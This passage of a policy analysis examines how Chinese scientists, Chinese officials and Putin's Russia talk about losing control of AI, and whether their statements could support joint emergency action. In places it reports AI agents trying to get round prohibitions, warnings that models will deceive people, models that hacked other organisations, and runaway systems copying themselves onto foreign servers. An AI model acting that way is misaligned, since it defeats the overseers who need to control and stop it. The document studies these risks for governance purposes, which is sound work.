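The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carries the full statement in both languages. The participants wanted governments and developers to set cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release. They wanted these thresholds fixed by a "legal compact" rather than by voluntary promises alone. They said the United States and China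 had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

The London statement doesn't use the phrase "red line", and it mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead. The participants may have chosen the more urgent problem. But they also reported that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and outperformed PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. If that is right, some systems were already close to the 2024 red lines on weapons and cyberattacks, or had crossed them.

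### Yao, Zeng, Xue and Zhang in their own words

Joint statements tend to flatten differences, and the four best-known Chinese participants don't worry about quite the same things.

Yao is the bluntest of the scientists. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans, and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". He thought the destruction could come from the machines themselves or from malicious people. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech. In June 2025 he warned that large models "will deceive people" once they become intelligent enough, according to the South China Morning Post, as cited by MIRI. But he isn't opposed to AI, and a month later he said that people worldwide could enjoy better lives if safety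 governance was done well (Yicai Global, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*).

Zeng briefed the UN Security Council in July 2023, at the debate where China's ambassador asked for a stop button. Zeng spoke of human extinction, which went further than the ambassador's mention of risks beyond human control. He expanded on this on 29 April 2026, when he and Xue joined a panel on Capitol Hill by video at the invitation of US Senator Bernie Sanders. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes the transcript. Zeng told Sanders that he and Xue had both backed a statement calling for a stop to superintelligence, which no Chinese official is known to have backed.

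Zeng says people can lose control by handing decisions to AI, or by becoming unable to tell whether, when and how to intervene, for instance because the system works too fast. He also argued, citing the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, that a provably 100% safe AI may be impossible. This slightly overstates what follows from their theorems, which rule out a single method that settles every question about every program. Engineers can still prove particular facts about a particular program.

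Zeng is more hopeful than his extinction warnings suggest. He disagreed with another panellist's bleak view of the future and thought a "super altruistic" AI might live alongside humans, if humans first learned to treat other species better.

Xue talked mainly about institutions. He called international efforts fragmented and blamed geopolitics, the speed of the technology, and uncertainty about the risks. He wanted "safe zones" where Chinese and American researchers could work together on safety. I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from the Tsinghua institute he heads, adds that these could include shared systems for monitoring risk. Xue also defended China's habit of not punishing companies heavily unless there is clear danger to the public. That is gentler than the Beijing statement he signed, though crossing a red line would presumably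 count as clear danger.

Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including scientists from China on the panel.

Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, has put more stress on money and engineering. At Ditchley he called it "crucial" for governments and companies to invest heavily in frontier safety research, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. His role in founding and attending the dialogues is probably stronger evidence of his views than this one sentence from a press release.

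### Chinese experts with doubts

Other Chinese experts see the danger as more remote or object to how foreigners describe it. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering argued in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) that large models mostly calculate the most likely output, have no genuine understanding of the physical world, and struggle with practical work in industry. These limits are a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could run a factory, but they are less reassuring about loss of control, because a system doesn't need to understand the physical world to break into computers. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that hacked other organisations, as disclosed four months after Wu's remarks, did their damage entirely through software.

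A commentary from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying leads, raises a more political objection. It argues that nobody can show conclusively whether the greatest AI risk is unemployment, discrimination, a superintelligent takeover or something else, so countries promote whichever risk suits them. In its view, American talk of "existential risks" from the most advanced models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it. The objection has some merit, but a warning that serves a company's interests can still be correct.

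Lu Chuanying, writing in the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, stressed that the route to human-level general AI is uncertain and that its arrival is unpredictable. This is a reason to doubt confident forecasts, including reassuring ones.

### How the scientists reach the state

Chinese academics often bring technical advice and foreign ideas to senior officials. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the committee whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI always to remain under human control. Zeng sits on a national AI governance committee. Xi Jinping praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter.

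The dialogues also give the scientists access to senior Chinese officials. After agreeing on the red lines in Beijing in 2024, the scientists presented them to officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. The organisers have an interest in reporting a warm reception, and officials can express enthusiasm at a meeting without committing to anything.

Politburo study sessions are a more direct route. In these sessions, invited experts brief the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body on chosen subjects. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the April 2025 session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi asked for almost the same three things in his July 2026 speech, so those ideas were at least 15 months old by then.

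Three months after the briefing, Zheng warned publicly that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human prediction and control. Concordia AI noted that he hadn't spoken publicly about such risks before. He may have told the Politburo the same thing at the briefing, or he may equally have taken up the subject because the leadership was interested in it.

### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

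The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) gives these experts a shared platform. It launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit, as China's answer to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and others. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and another research centre under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions, along with advising the government.

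A document presented at the launch borrows from the scientists, calling for agreement on red lines and for means to curb the spread and operation of "dangerous models", close to the wording of the 2024 Beijing statement. The English version also proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for giving early warning (进行预警) of such systems, without a threshold that a model can be measured against.

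As of mid-2025, CnAISDA didn't test models itself, although some of its members did, and it appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. Britain's AI Safety Institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, which suggests it was aimed at foreign readers.

CnAISDA's official standing became a little clearer that July, when Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at China's main economic planning agency, said publicly that several institutions had founded it with government support. Huo and a Shanghai vice mayor spoke at its conference session, according to Secrss (2025). Members also released updated safety commitments for Chinese companies there. In an emergency, CnAISDA could help a foreign government find the right Chinese expert quickly, but nothing in its known mandate would let it order a company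 to shut down a model.

### Are the signatures evidence of state policy?

There is a reasonable case that the scientists' red lines reflect official views. Two employees of CAICT, a ministry's research body, signed the Shanghai statement, and they are unlikely to have done so against the ministry's wishes. Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, which makes it harder for prominent professors to campaign abroad for something the leadership opposes. The government has also let the dialogues meet in Beijing and Shanghai and has backed an association that repeats some of the dialogues' language.

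Beijing also seems comfortable being represented by someone who warns of extinction. Zeng served on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the Bletchley countries commissioned. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries and three international bodies each nominated a panel member (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Zeng is again among the contributors, so China probably nominated him.

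One argument against reading these statements as Chinese policy is that people signed as individuals. When Yao and Zeng signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, a note said that affiliations did "not imply institutional endorsement". Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and nobody takes his signature as American policy. Singer and colleagues also judged that the CnAISDA group held a minority position in a Chinese policy debate dominated by development, and that the government probably backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions.

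The signatures are fairly good evidence of what Beijing tolerates and of the advice available to its leaders, but we can infer little from them about what it has decided. The government has had access to the five red lines since March 2024, and neither its 2025 action plan nor Xi's 2026 speech adopted them.

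## Moscow's position: sovereignty first, outside the AI safety summits

Russia signed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Paris statement, both of which China signed. When Vladimir Putin talks about control of AI, he usually means Russian rather than foreign control. He came closest to describing loss of control in November 2026, when he told a Moscow conference that AI agents were growing more cunning and trying to get round prohibitions. But Russia's new AI law, passed four months earlier, appears to do nothing about that danger. A foreign request to shut down servers in Russia would also raise the fear of outside interference that Putin has stressed for years.

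### The summit guest lists

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 27 governments besides Britain's as confirmed attendees, including Ukraine but not Russia. It also lists Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences from China, but no Russian companies or universities. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments, again including Ukraine but not Russia.

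Neither list shows who was invited, so the claim that the hosts kept Russia out is an inference. It is a fairly safe one for Bletchley, because Britain was arming Ukraine and had imposed heavy sanctions on Russia. Downing Street defended China's invitation by arguing that all the world leaders in AI should come, according to The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI safety summit* (2023). Russia's technology might not have met that standard, but Kenya and Rwanda attended, and neither was a leader in AI.

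Russia did not sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025, probably more because of its wartime relations with France than because of the text, which was broad and gave Moscow no obvious reason to object. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 should not be counted as part of this pattern. India has kept close ties with Moscow, and both belong to BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies, so India had no comparable reason to leave Russia out.

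At the Bletchley and Seoul summits, Chinese companies and institutes could meet the people who run safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, an opportunity that Russian experts missed. Those contacts would be useful in an emergency, when someone has to judge quickly whether a warning is genuine.

### What Putin means by control

In his best-known remark about AI, Putin told Russian schoolchildren in September 2017 that whoever leads in the field "will become the ruler of the world". Meyer (2017) pointed out in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that Putin was also arguing against a monopoly. He promised that if Russia led in AI, it would share its knowledge as it shares nuclear technology. Russia wasn't leading, so the promise didn't require it to share anything at the time.

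In November 2023, three weeks after the Bletchley summit, Putin objected to a Western monopoly on AI. Speaking at the annual AI conference of Sberbank, a state-owned bank that also develops AI, he complained that some Western search engines and generative models ignored Russian language and culture. He called their domination "unacceptable and dangerous", according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023). He also rejected bans on AI, arguing that others would then develop it and Russia would fall behind.

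In the same speech he predicted an international agreement on AI, which countries would want "when they feel the threat of its uncontrolled spread", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight ‘Dangerous’ Western Monopoly*. He probably meant people and governments using AI without rules, since he went on to mention "uncontrolled activities in this sphere". But waiting until countries feel threatened is a bad approach to loss of control, because governments may still be writing the procedures while an AI system is already spreading.

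Two years later he treated dependence on foreign models as a security problem. He argued in TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies* that such models can shape the worldview of entire countries. He wanted state governance, security and law enforcement to rely only on Russian technology, according to TASS's *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions* (2025). His concern has some basis, since a chatbot can influence what its users believe, and a government that runs its police on a foreign company's software has to trust that company.

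The subject came up again in December 2025 at Putin's human rights council, an advisory body. Sokolov describes the exchange in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Igor Ashmanov, a technology entrepreneur who campaigns for "digital sovereignty", warned that officials were using Western language models for daily work and would leak state secrets. Putin acknowledged the risks but insisted that AI adoption was irreversible. He wanted AI under strict human control, which Sokolov takes to mean control by the state. That reading fits the exchange, because Ashmanov was complaining about foreign access to secrets, not about AI disobeying people.

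At a government meeting on 10 April 2026, Putin asked for Russian foundation models (large general-purpose models on which developers build other products) with "a maximal level of sovereignty". TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models* reports that Russian companies should carry out the full cycle of development so that Russian engineers can manage all of a model's parameters. He tied this to defence, according to TASS, and ordered a national plan for deploying AI. The agenda also included risk assessment and promoting Russian products abroad, according to *Putin orders major AI project* (2026).

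Sovereignty in this sense could make a Russian model somewhat safer, because engineers who trained a system are more likely to find out why it misbehaves than engineers who rent it from abroad. But sovereignty would be little help with a foreign model that had copied itself onto Russian servers.

### The 2026 law and the older documents

In July 2026, Russia's parliament passed a federal law to support AI development. Most of it took effect on 1 September, and some provisions follow in March 2027. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* gives a detailed but hostile account, treating the law mainly as a propaganda tool.

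The law defines a large foundation model by three conditions:

- It has at least one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- Its developer trained it on enormous volumes of text, images and audio.
- It can perform tasks at a level comparable to human cognitive abilities.

The size condition is very loose, since OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. Human-level ability is much stricter, but an official would struggle to test it. None of the three conditions depends on whether a model can act on its own, copy itself or break into computers.

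The main duties apply to developers who want their models to count as "sovereign". Russians must control more than half of the company, and the company must train the model, run it and store users' data inside Russia. The model must also pass a check that it conforms to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", using a procedure that the government sets. In return, the government can reserve sensitive uses, from state information systems to banking, for sovereign models. Their developers also get access to state data and broad permission to train on copyrighted work.

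None of the duties that the Ukraine Crisis Media Center describes concerns loss of control. They don't require developers to test whether a model can evade its operators, report serious incidents or keep a way to shut the model down. The law may contain more on safety than this, since a critic looking for censorship could have overlooked technical clauses. But the values check tests what a model says, and a model could pass it and still break out of its developer's network.

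Russia's national AI strategy, first approved in 2019, includes a security principle that nobody should use AI to harm people deliberately and that users should reduce bad consequences in general. The second part is so broad that it could cover loss of control or almost any other bad outcome.

The AI ethics code that Russian companies signed in 2021 addresses loss of control more directly. Its passage on AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves says developers should cooperate to identify work on "strong" AI (AI with general abilities like a human's) and prevent the threats it may bring. The code adds that the state should control the use of strong AI. However, the code is voluntary and does not say what the state would do if a developer lost control of a system.

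In February 2026 Putin created an AI commission that could take up loss of control. Its job includes analysing "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinating measures to "neutralize" them, according to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026). Its members include the digital development minister, Sberbank's chief executive and Alexander Bortnikov, the director of the Federal Security Service (FSB). A foreign government would need to reach these people to discuss loss of control. But with so many security officials involved, the commission may well see a runaway AI first as a possible foreign attack.

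### The November 2026 speech

When Putin returned to Sberbank's conference on 26 November 2026, he said AI had reached "a qualitatively different level of autonomy", according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. He said models that had only answered questions a couple of years earlier were becoming the brains of agents, which plan their work, connect to other devices and correct their own mistakes.

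Putin then called for defining which steps agents may not take without human control and participation. Life.ru quotes him as saying that agents are becoming "smarter and more cunning" and that they get round, or try to get round, certain prohibitions. This remark goes well beyond the danger he described elsewhere in the speech, human error and malice, because an agent that evades its owner's rules is acting outside human direction. He did not discuss whether people could still stop such an agent.

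The remark is less dramatic in context. He was discussing agents that take part in business, and he also proposed rules for contracts that AI systems make and carry out. The limits he wants could end up mostly covering which purchases need a human signature.

He spoke more about foreign control. He said Russia must not end up in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). Kommersant reported that he thought it no less dangerous for outsiders to use a program covertly for their own purposes, and that he reminded the audience of the foreign partners who "simply left" and put Russian businesses in difficulty. He presumably meant the Western companies that pulled out after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

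China's ambassador Zhang Jun asked the Security Council in 2023 for a stop button that people could always press. Putin fears that the wrong people could control such a button. The two positions are compatible as long as each country presses only its own button, but stopping a runaway AI in several countries would require governments to act on each other's requests.

Putin insisted that Russia must set its own requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its models, and opposed "excessive prohibitions". He also proposed updating the national AI strategy for the period to 2036, according to Izvestia. The remark about cunning is so far only a few sentences in a speech, but it will look like the start of a policy if the new strategy contains specific limits on agents.

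### At the United Nations and beside China

When the UN Security Council first debated AI in July 2023, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Council should be discussing the subject. He preferred expert discussion in specialised forums, which he thought could take several years. Russia similarly wants talks on military AI to stay in an existing expert group on autonomous weapons.

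Moscow has been more relaxed about UN bodies that only study AI. The General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Russia and China voted for the appointment of its 40 members in February 2026, and the United States voted against. The panel assesses evidence and has no role in an emergency, so the vote committed Russia to very little. Putin said in October 2026 that it would be good to develop rules for AI in time, "in the interests of all humanity", according to RT. In late November, Sputnik promoted a Russian initiative at the UN as a challenge to the "Western grip on AI".

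Much of Russia's other diplomacy on AI has aimed to build groups that the West doesn't lead. Putin announced a BRICS alliance for AI development in 2024, according to the magazine Profile. In May 2026 he announced an alliance of scientists and businesses from several countries, with plans for shared computing infrastructure (*Putin announces international AI alliance*, 2026). Russia also joined the founding signatories of China's World AI Cooperation Organization that July. These bodies could give Russian and Chinese officials useful contacts, but their stated purpose is development.

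In the joint statement that Xi and Putin signed in May 2024, Russia welcomed China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and the two governments agreed to consult regularly on AI and coordinate their positions when international bodies discuss its regulation. They also opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral sanctions to hold back other countries' AI. BRICS leaders took a similar position in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, putting the UN at the centre of AI governance and defending each state's right to regulate AI at home.

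Still, Moscow and Beijing differ in ways that matter for loss of control:

- **What they warn about.** Xi has named loss of control and asked for early warning and emergency response. Putin has described agents that evade prohibitions, but his proposed remedy is to limit their powers beforehand.
- **Whom they talk to.** China attended Bletchley and Seoul, and in September 2026 it agreed with Washington on a channel for warnings about AI incidents. The United States and Russia have no such channel.
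- **What they want from foreign technology.** China has strong models of its own and encourages other countries to use them. Russia is trying to protect its developers from foreign models, Chinese ones included. The explanatory note to Russia's AI law names China's DeepSeek as a competitor alongside ChatGPT and Gemini, according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center.

A 2023 commentary in The Moscow Times predicted that Russia would eventually lobby China to accept it as a junior partner, and that both would back an "AI ethics" suited to authoritarian governments. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center sees signs of this in work by Harvard researchers, who found that Russian models censor topics in China's domestic politics while Chinese models restrict discussion of Russian politicians. The Center calls this a tacit agreement, but cautious developers in each country could also be avoiding trouble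 independently. Either way, the finding concerns what chatbots may say, and is poor evidence that the two states would cooperate over an AI system nobody could stop.

### Why Moscow has said so little

One explanation is that Russia is too far behind in AI for the danger to feel real. Sokolov cites a website run by the Higher School of Economics, a state university in Moscow, that puts Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. Russia hopes to make 28-nanometre chips, a 2011 technology, by 2030, while the leaders already use 3-nanometre chips. A Russian computer marketed in December 2025 as the country's most powerful AI platform can hold up to 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which the United States bans from export to Russia.

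Russia has hardly any frontier developers to regulate, which probably explains why its law has no rules for them. But it doesn't explain Moscow's silence about systems built elsewhere. Countries that build no frontier models can still be harmed by them, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning about control.

The war almost certainly kept Russia from attending the Bletchley summit and signing its declaration, but it doesn't explain Putin's priorities. He could have raised loss of control at the UN, in BRICS or at Sberbank's conference, but for years he used these platforms to talk about monopoly and foreign values. He was already worried about an AI monopoly in 2017, five years before the full-scale invasion.

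Sovereignty explains more of the evidence, including the ownership rules in the 2026 law, the demand for Russian models in the police and security services, and Putin's fear of the foreign button. It also helps explain why the ethics code's answer to "strong" AI is state control. But a purely political idea of control doesn't cover agents that evade prohibitions, since a Russian agent on a Russian server could do that too. Putin's November remark suggests that he has begun to see this second problem, perhaps because the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in July made the evidence hard to ignore.

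The explanations also reinforce each other. Falling behind makes Russia more dependent on foreign technology, and sanctions make that dependence more dangerous. If the war ended and Russia received invitations but still refused to discuss incidents, exclusion would look much weaker as an explanation than it does now.

### What Russia could do in an emergency

Russia could matter in an AI emergency even without building a frontier model, because it has many places where one could run. Industry ratings rank it eleventh in the world for data centre density, according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center. Some of the hardware is smuggled, so foreign investigators might not know it exists.

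Russia may be able to act against a runaway AI faster than some democracies, if its leaders decide to. Under a law in force since March 2026, the digital ministry keeps a register of data centres. The authorities already block websites and slow down platforms, and the state owns Rostelecom, one of the main network operators. They built these powers largely for censorship, but the same tools could cut off a server hosting a runaway AI.

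Criminal groups are a harder problem. Russian-speaking gangs run some of the best-known ransomware operations, and one of them might steal a dangerous model, run it for profit and lose control of it. Russia does not extradite its own citizens, so only Russian police could arrest a Russian gang operating there. In one encouraging precedent, the FSB announced in January 2022 that it had arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and such cooperation largely collapsed.

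Moscow also has some reason of its own to cooperate. According to Life.ru, digital minister Maksut Shadayev called October 2026 a "black October" for attacks on Russian information systems and said neural networks had made software vulnerabilities much easier to find. A government facing such attacks would want to know if an escaped foreign system was about to add to them, though it might also suspect that the escape was a cover story.

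Russia could veto a UN Security Council resolution ordering all states to shut down an AI system, as could the other four permanent members, China, the United States, Britain and France. A veto wouldn't stop willing governments from acting on servers in their own territory, and in a fast-moving crisis they would be unlikely to wait for a vote. The veto would matter more if the crisis lasted weeks, the system survived in countries that refused to help, and other governments wanted legal authority to put pressure on them.

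### Could the Manchester Compact include Russia?

British prime minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Russia is a member of the G20, so Britain would not choose the guest list as it did for Bletchley. Membership does not fully guarantee an invitation, since Donald Trump announced in 2025 that the United States would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit. Putin is unlikely to attend in person, because the International Criminal Court has issued a warrant for his arrest and Britain is a member of the court, but he could send a minister.

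Human oversight should be easy for Moscow to accept, since Putin asked for limits on AI agents only four days before Burnham's announcement. Independent checks would be much harder to reconcile with Putin's insistence that Russia alone sets requirements for its models. Disclosing incidents could reveal weaknesses in systems that he considers essential to defence.

The G20 works by consensus, so Britain would have to choose between a weaker text that Russia can accept and a stronger one that only willing members sign. The stronger text would be better for regulating developers, since few of them are Russian. To prepare for emergencies, Britain could separately ask every G20 member to name an office to receive warnings about AI incidents. This would not require inspections or give foreigners control over a member's AI systems.

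Putin may prefer to host his own meeting. In May 2026 he proposed that Russia host a high-level international meeting on AI in 2027, the year of Britain's presidency.

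## Three views of whether the stated concern can support joint action

Chinese officials say they fear losing control of AI, and Putin has begun to describe agents that get around their orders. Analysts disagree about whether anyone could rely on these statements in an emergency. Some think the fear is real and shared enough to support joint action (the shared-danger view). Others think the statements serve other purposes (the ulterior-motive view). A third group thinks sincerity hardly matters, because narrow cooperation would serve each government's interests anyway (the self-interest view). Nearly all of these analysts write about China and the United States and say little about Russia.

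### Shared danger

If an AI system escaped from an American or Chinese laboratory and spread to the other country's servers, it would damage networks in both countries and benefit neither. On this view, the two governments therefore have a reason to help each other even while they compete over almost everything else.

According to MIRI, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called in April 2025 for the two countries to build trust and cooperate on AI's existential risks. *MAD problem* (The Economist, 2026) quotes Xue Lan as saying at the event in the US Capitol, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." Huang Jing of Shanghai International Studies University told Phoenix TV that out-of-control AI would threaten all humanity, and listed three benefits of cooperation (*为何此时推进AI对话？ (凤凰卫视, 2026)*). A Western sceptic would point out that two of the three were about technological progress and development.

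Some Americans agree. Emily Otto, writing in the Center for European Policy Analysis collection *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), sees common ground in the control problem and expects that either country would try frantically to stop an AI that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* cites China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan is better evidence than a conference speech because Chinese officials wrote it for their own use. But "AI security incidents" could include much besides loss of control.

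### What MIRI's memo can show

MIRI's memo is the fullest collection of evidence for the shared-danger view. MIRI presents its 13 entries as demonstrating a Chinese desire to coordinate on AI. Eight are about the Chinese government or texts it endorsed, and five are about experts and their association, CnAISDA. The list includes fewer experts than it suggests, because Zeng Yi is the sole subject of two entries, shares another with Xue, and appears again as one of CnAISDA's leaders.

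Of the eight official entries, only those from Xi, Zhang Jun and TC260 quote anything about AI escaping human control. The other five are about competition between countries, nuclear weapons or international cooperation in general. MIRI's selection is favourable to China, but also a bit haphazard. It quotes both the Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration but leaves out the passages on control in each.

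MIRI quotes Zhang's phrase "stop button" correctly. The Economist's report that Chinese diplomats had suggested "pausing" AI development may come from the mistranslated UN record.

The memo is enough to show that Chinese leaders do talk about losing control of AI. It can't show how often they do so or what they would give up to prevent it, because MIRI included nothing that pointed the other way. A hostile researcher could compile an equally accurate list of 13 quotations about technology barriers from the same speeches.

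Most of the quotations do little to show which of the three views is right. A government that feared runaway AI would give speeches like Xi's, but so would one that wanted chips, prestige and a say over global rules. TC260's warning about self-improving AI is a partial exception, because the committee writes mainly for Chinese developers, who have no power over American chip policy.

MIRI could have tested its claim by taking every speech on AI by senior Chinese officials in a given year, counting how many raised loss of control, and noting what else the speakers asked for. An even better test would collect decisions in which China gave something up.

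### Why a shared danger might not be enough

Climate diplomacy gives some reason to doubt the shared-danger view. Climate change also threatens both China and the United States, as both governments have said, yet Beijing broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. A similar dispute might end talks on AI.

One reply is that climate damage builds up over decades, so a few months without talks change little, whereas Beijing would have to deal with a runaway AI on Chinese servers the same day. This seems right for an emergency already under way, but it is less convincing about preparation, because governments have to agree on contacts and procedures beforehand, when the danger still feels more remote than their quarrel.

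Kevin Allison, writing in the same collection as Otto, objects that the two sides define risk differently and that Beijing's overriding concern is protecting the Communist Party. But a party that wants control over everything also has reason to fear a system that nobody can control. Allison's point probably matters more for disclosure. If an escaped Chinese model embarrassed the Party, officials might work equally hard to stop it and to hide it from foreigners.

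### Ulterior motives, as seen from Washington

Chris McGuire makes the most detailed American case for distrust in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, argues that Beijing sees safety talks as a chance to get the technology it needs to catch up. At the only earlier round of talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side spent its time complaining about chip controls.

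McGuire also draws on Chinese military writing about arms control. Leading strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have said that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. In Beijing, Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy, mentioned how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination. His Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" (Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*).

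Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, was also sceptical. He told The Economist that China's stated concerns were performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". Another sceptic, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, expected Xi to use the September 2026 summit to reassert China's status as America's peer and seek easy concessions.

McGuire proposes "maximum pressure", in which Washington would close the gaps in its chip controls and widen its AI lead from eight months to 18 or 24. McGuire argues that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep to an agreement for fear of being caught breaking it. McGuire doesn't want to wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which led the Americans and Soviets to agree on their first crisis hotline within nine months.

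Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally wary of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart, partly because of the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century. If he is right, a wider American lead could make Beijing less willing to sign anything. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) similarly doubts that negotiating from declared superiority will produce binding commitments soon.

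The lead may also be hard to widen. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). This doesn't refute McGuire, because he wanted much tighter controls than the ones in force.

### Ulterior motives, as seen from Beijing

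On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" whose true agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times' news report *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributed Amodei's claims to commercial interests and fear of competition.

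Hu Xijin, the paper's former editor, thought Amodei wanted to turn the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI. In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, Hu (2026) cites Amodei's requests for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on "distillation" (training a model on another model's outputs).

Li Yuhua compares the proposed joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history that was a trap for the guest (虎嗅网's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026)). He argues that if China joins, it may have to accept model testing, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, all based on existing American standards. If it refuses, Americans will accuse it of rejecting responsibility for global safety. Either outcome could happen even if every American involved was sincere.

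These critics could cite Amodei's own conditions. Guancha, a Shanghai news site, noted that he wanted any near-term slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, and any agreement with China to include strict verification (*AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国 (观察者网, 2026)*). He also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports.

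The distrust extends to engineers, whose help a government would need in an emergency. According to Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read blog post that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI to everyone openly and cheaply. Liu was worried about who would own the technology, not about whether to believe an incident report, but someone who distrusts a company's motives may also be slow to act on its warning.

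### The same argument twice

American and Chinese sceptics make nearly the same argument about each other:

| Step | About Beijing | About American AI companies and Washington |
|---|---|---|
| The warning comes with a convenient demand | Lift chip controls | Tighten chip controls and stop distillation |
| The speaker's side doesn't act frightened | DeepSeek's V4 documents left out safeguards common in American labs | OpenAI and Anthropic largely resumed training after the July hacking incidents |
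| So the concern is a pretext | It is performative (Fedasiuk) | It is meant to curb Chinese AI (Global Times) |
| An agreement would be a trap | China would take the technology and break the deal (McGuire) | American standards would become everyone's rules (Li) |

The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because people can benefit from a warning and still believe it. Hu avoids this mistake. He accepts that Amodei really wants to remove the risk, but accuses him of also wanting to hold China back. Such mixed motives are probably normal on both sides. As for the second step, The Economist suggests that Chinese labs may be lax because their models are not yet dangerous enough, or because they lack time and money for testing.

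The two suspicions reinforce each other. McGuire wants Washington to combine safety talks with controls that widen the American lead, which is what Hu suspects Americans of doing. When Chinese diplomats respond by complaining about the controls, they confirm McGuire's account of them.

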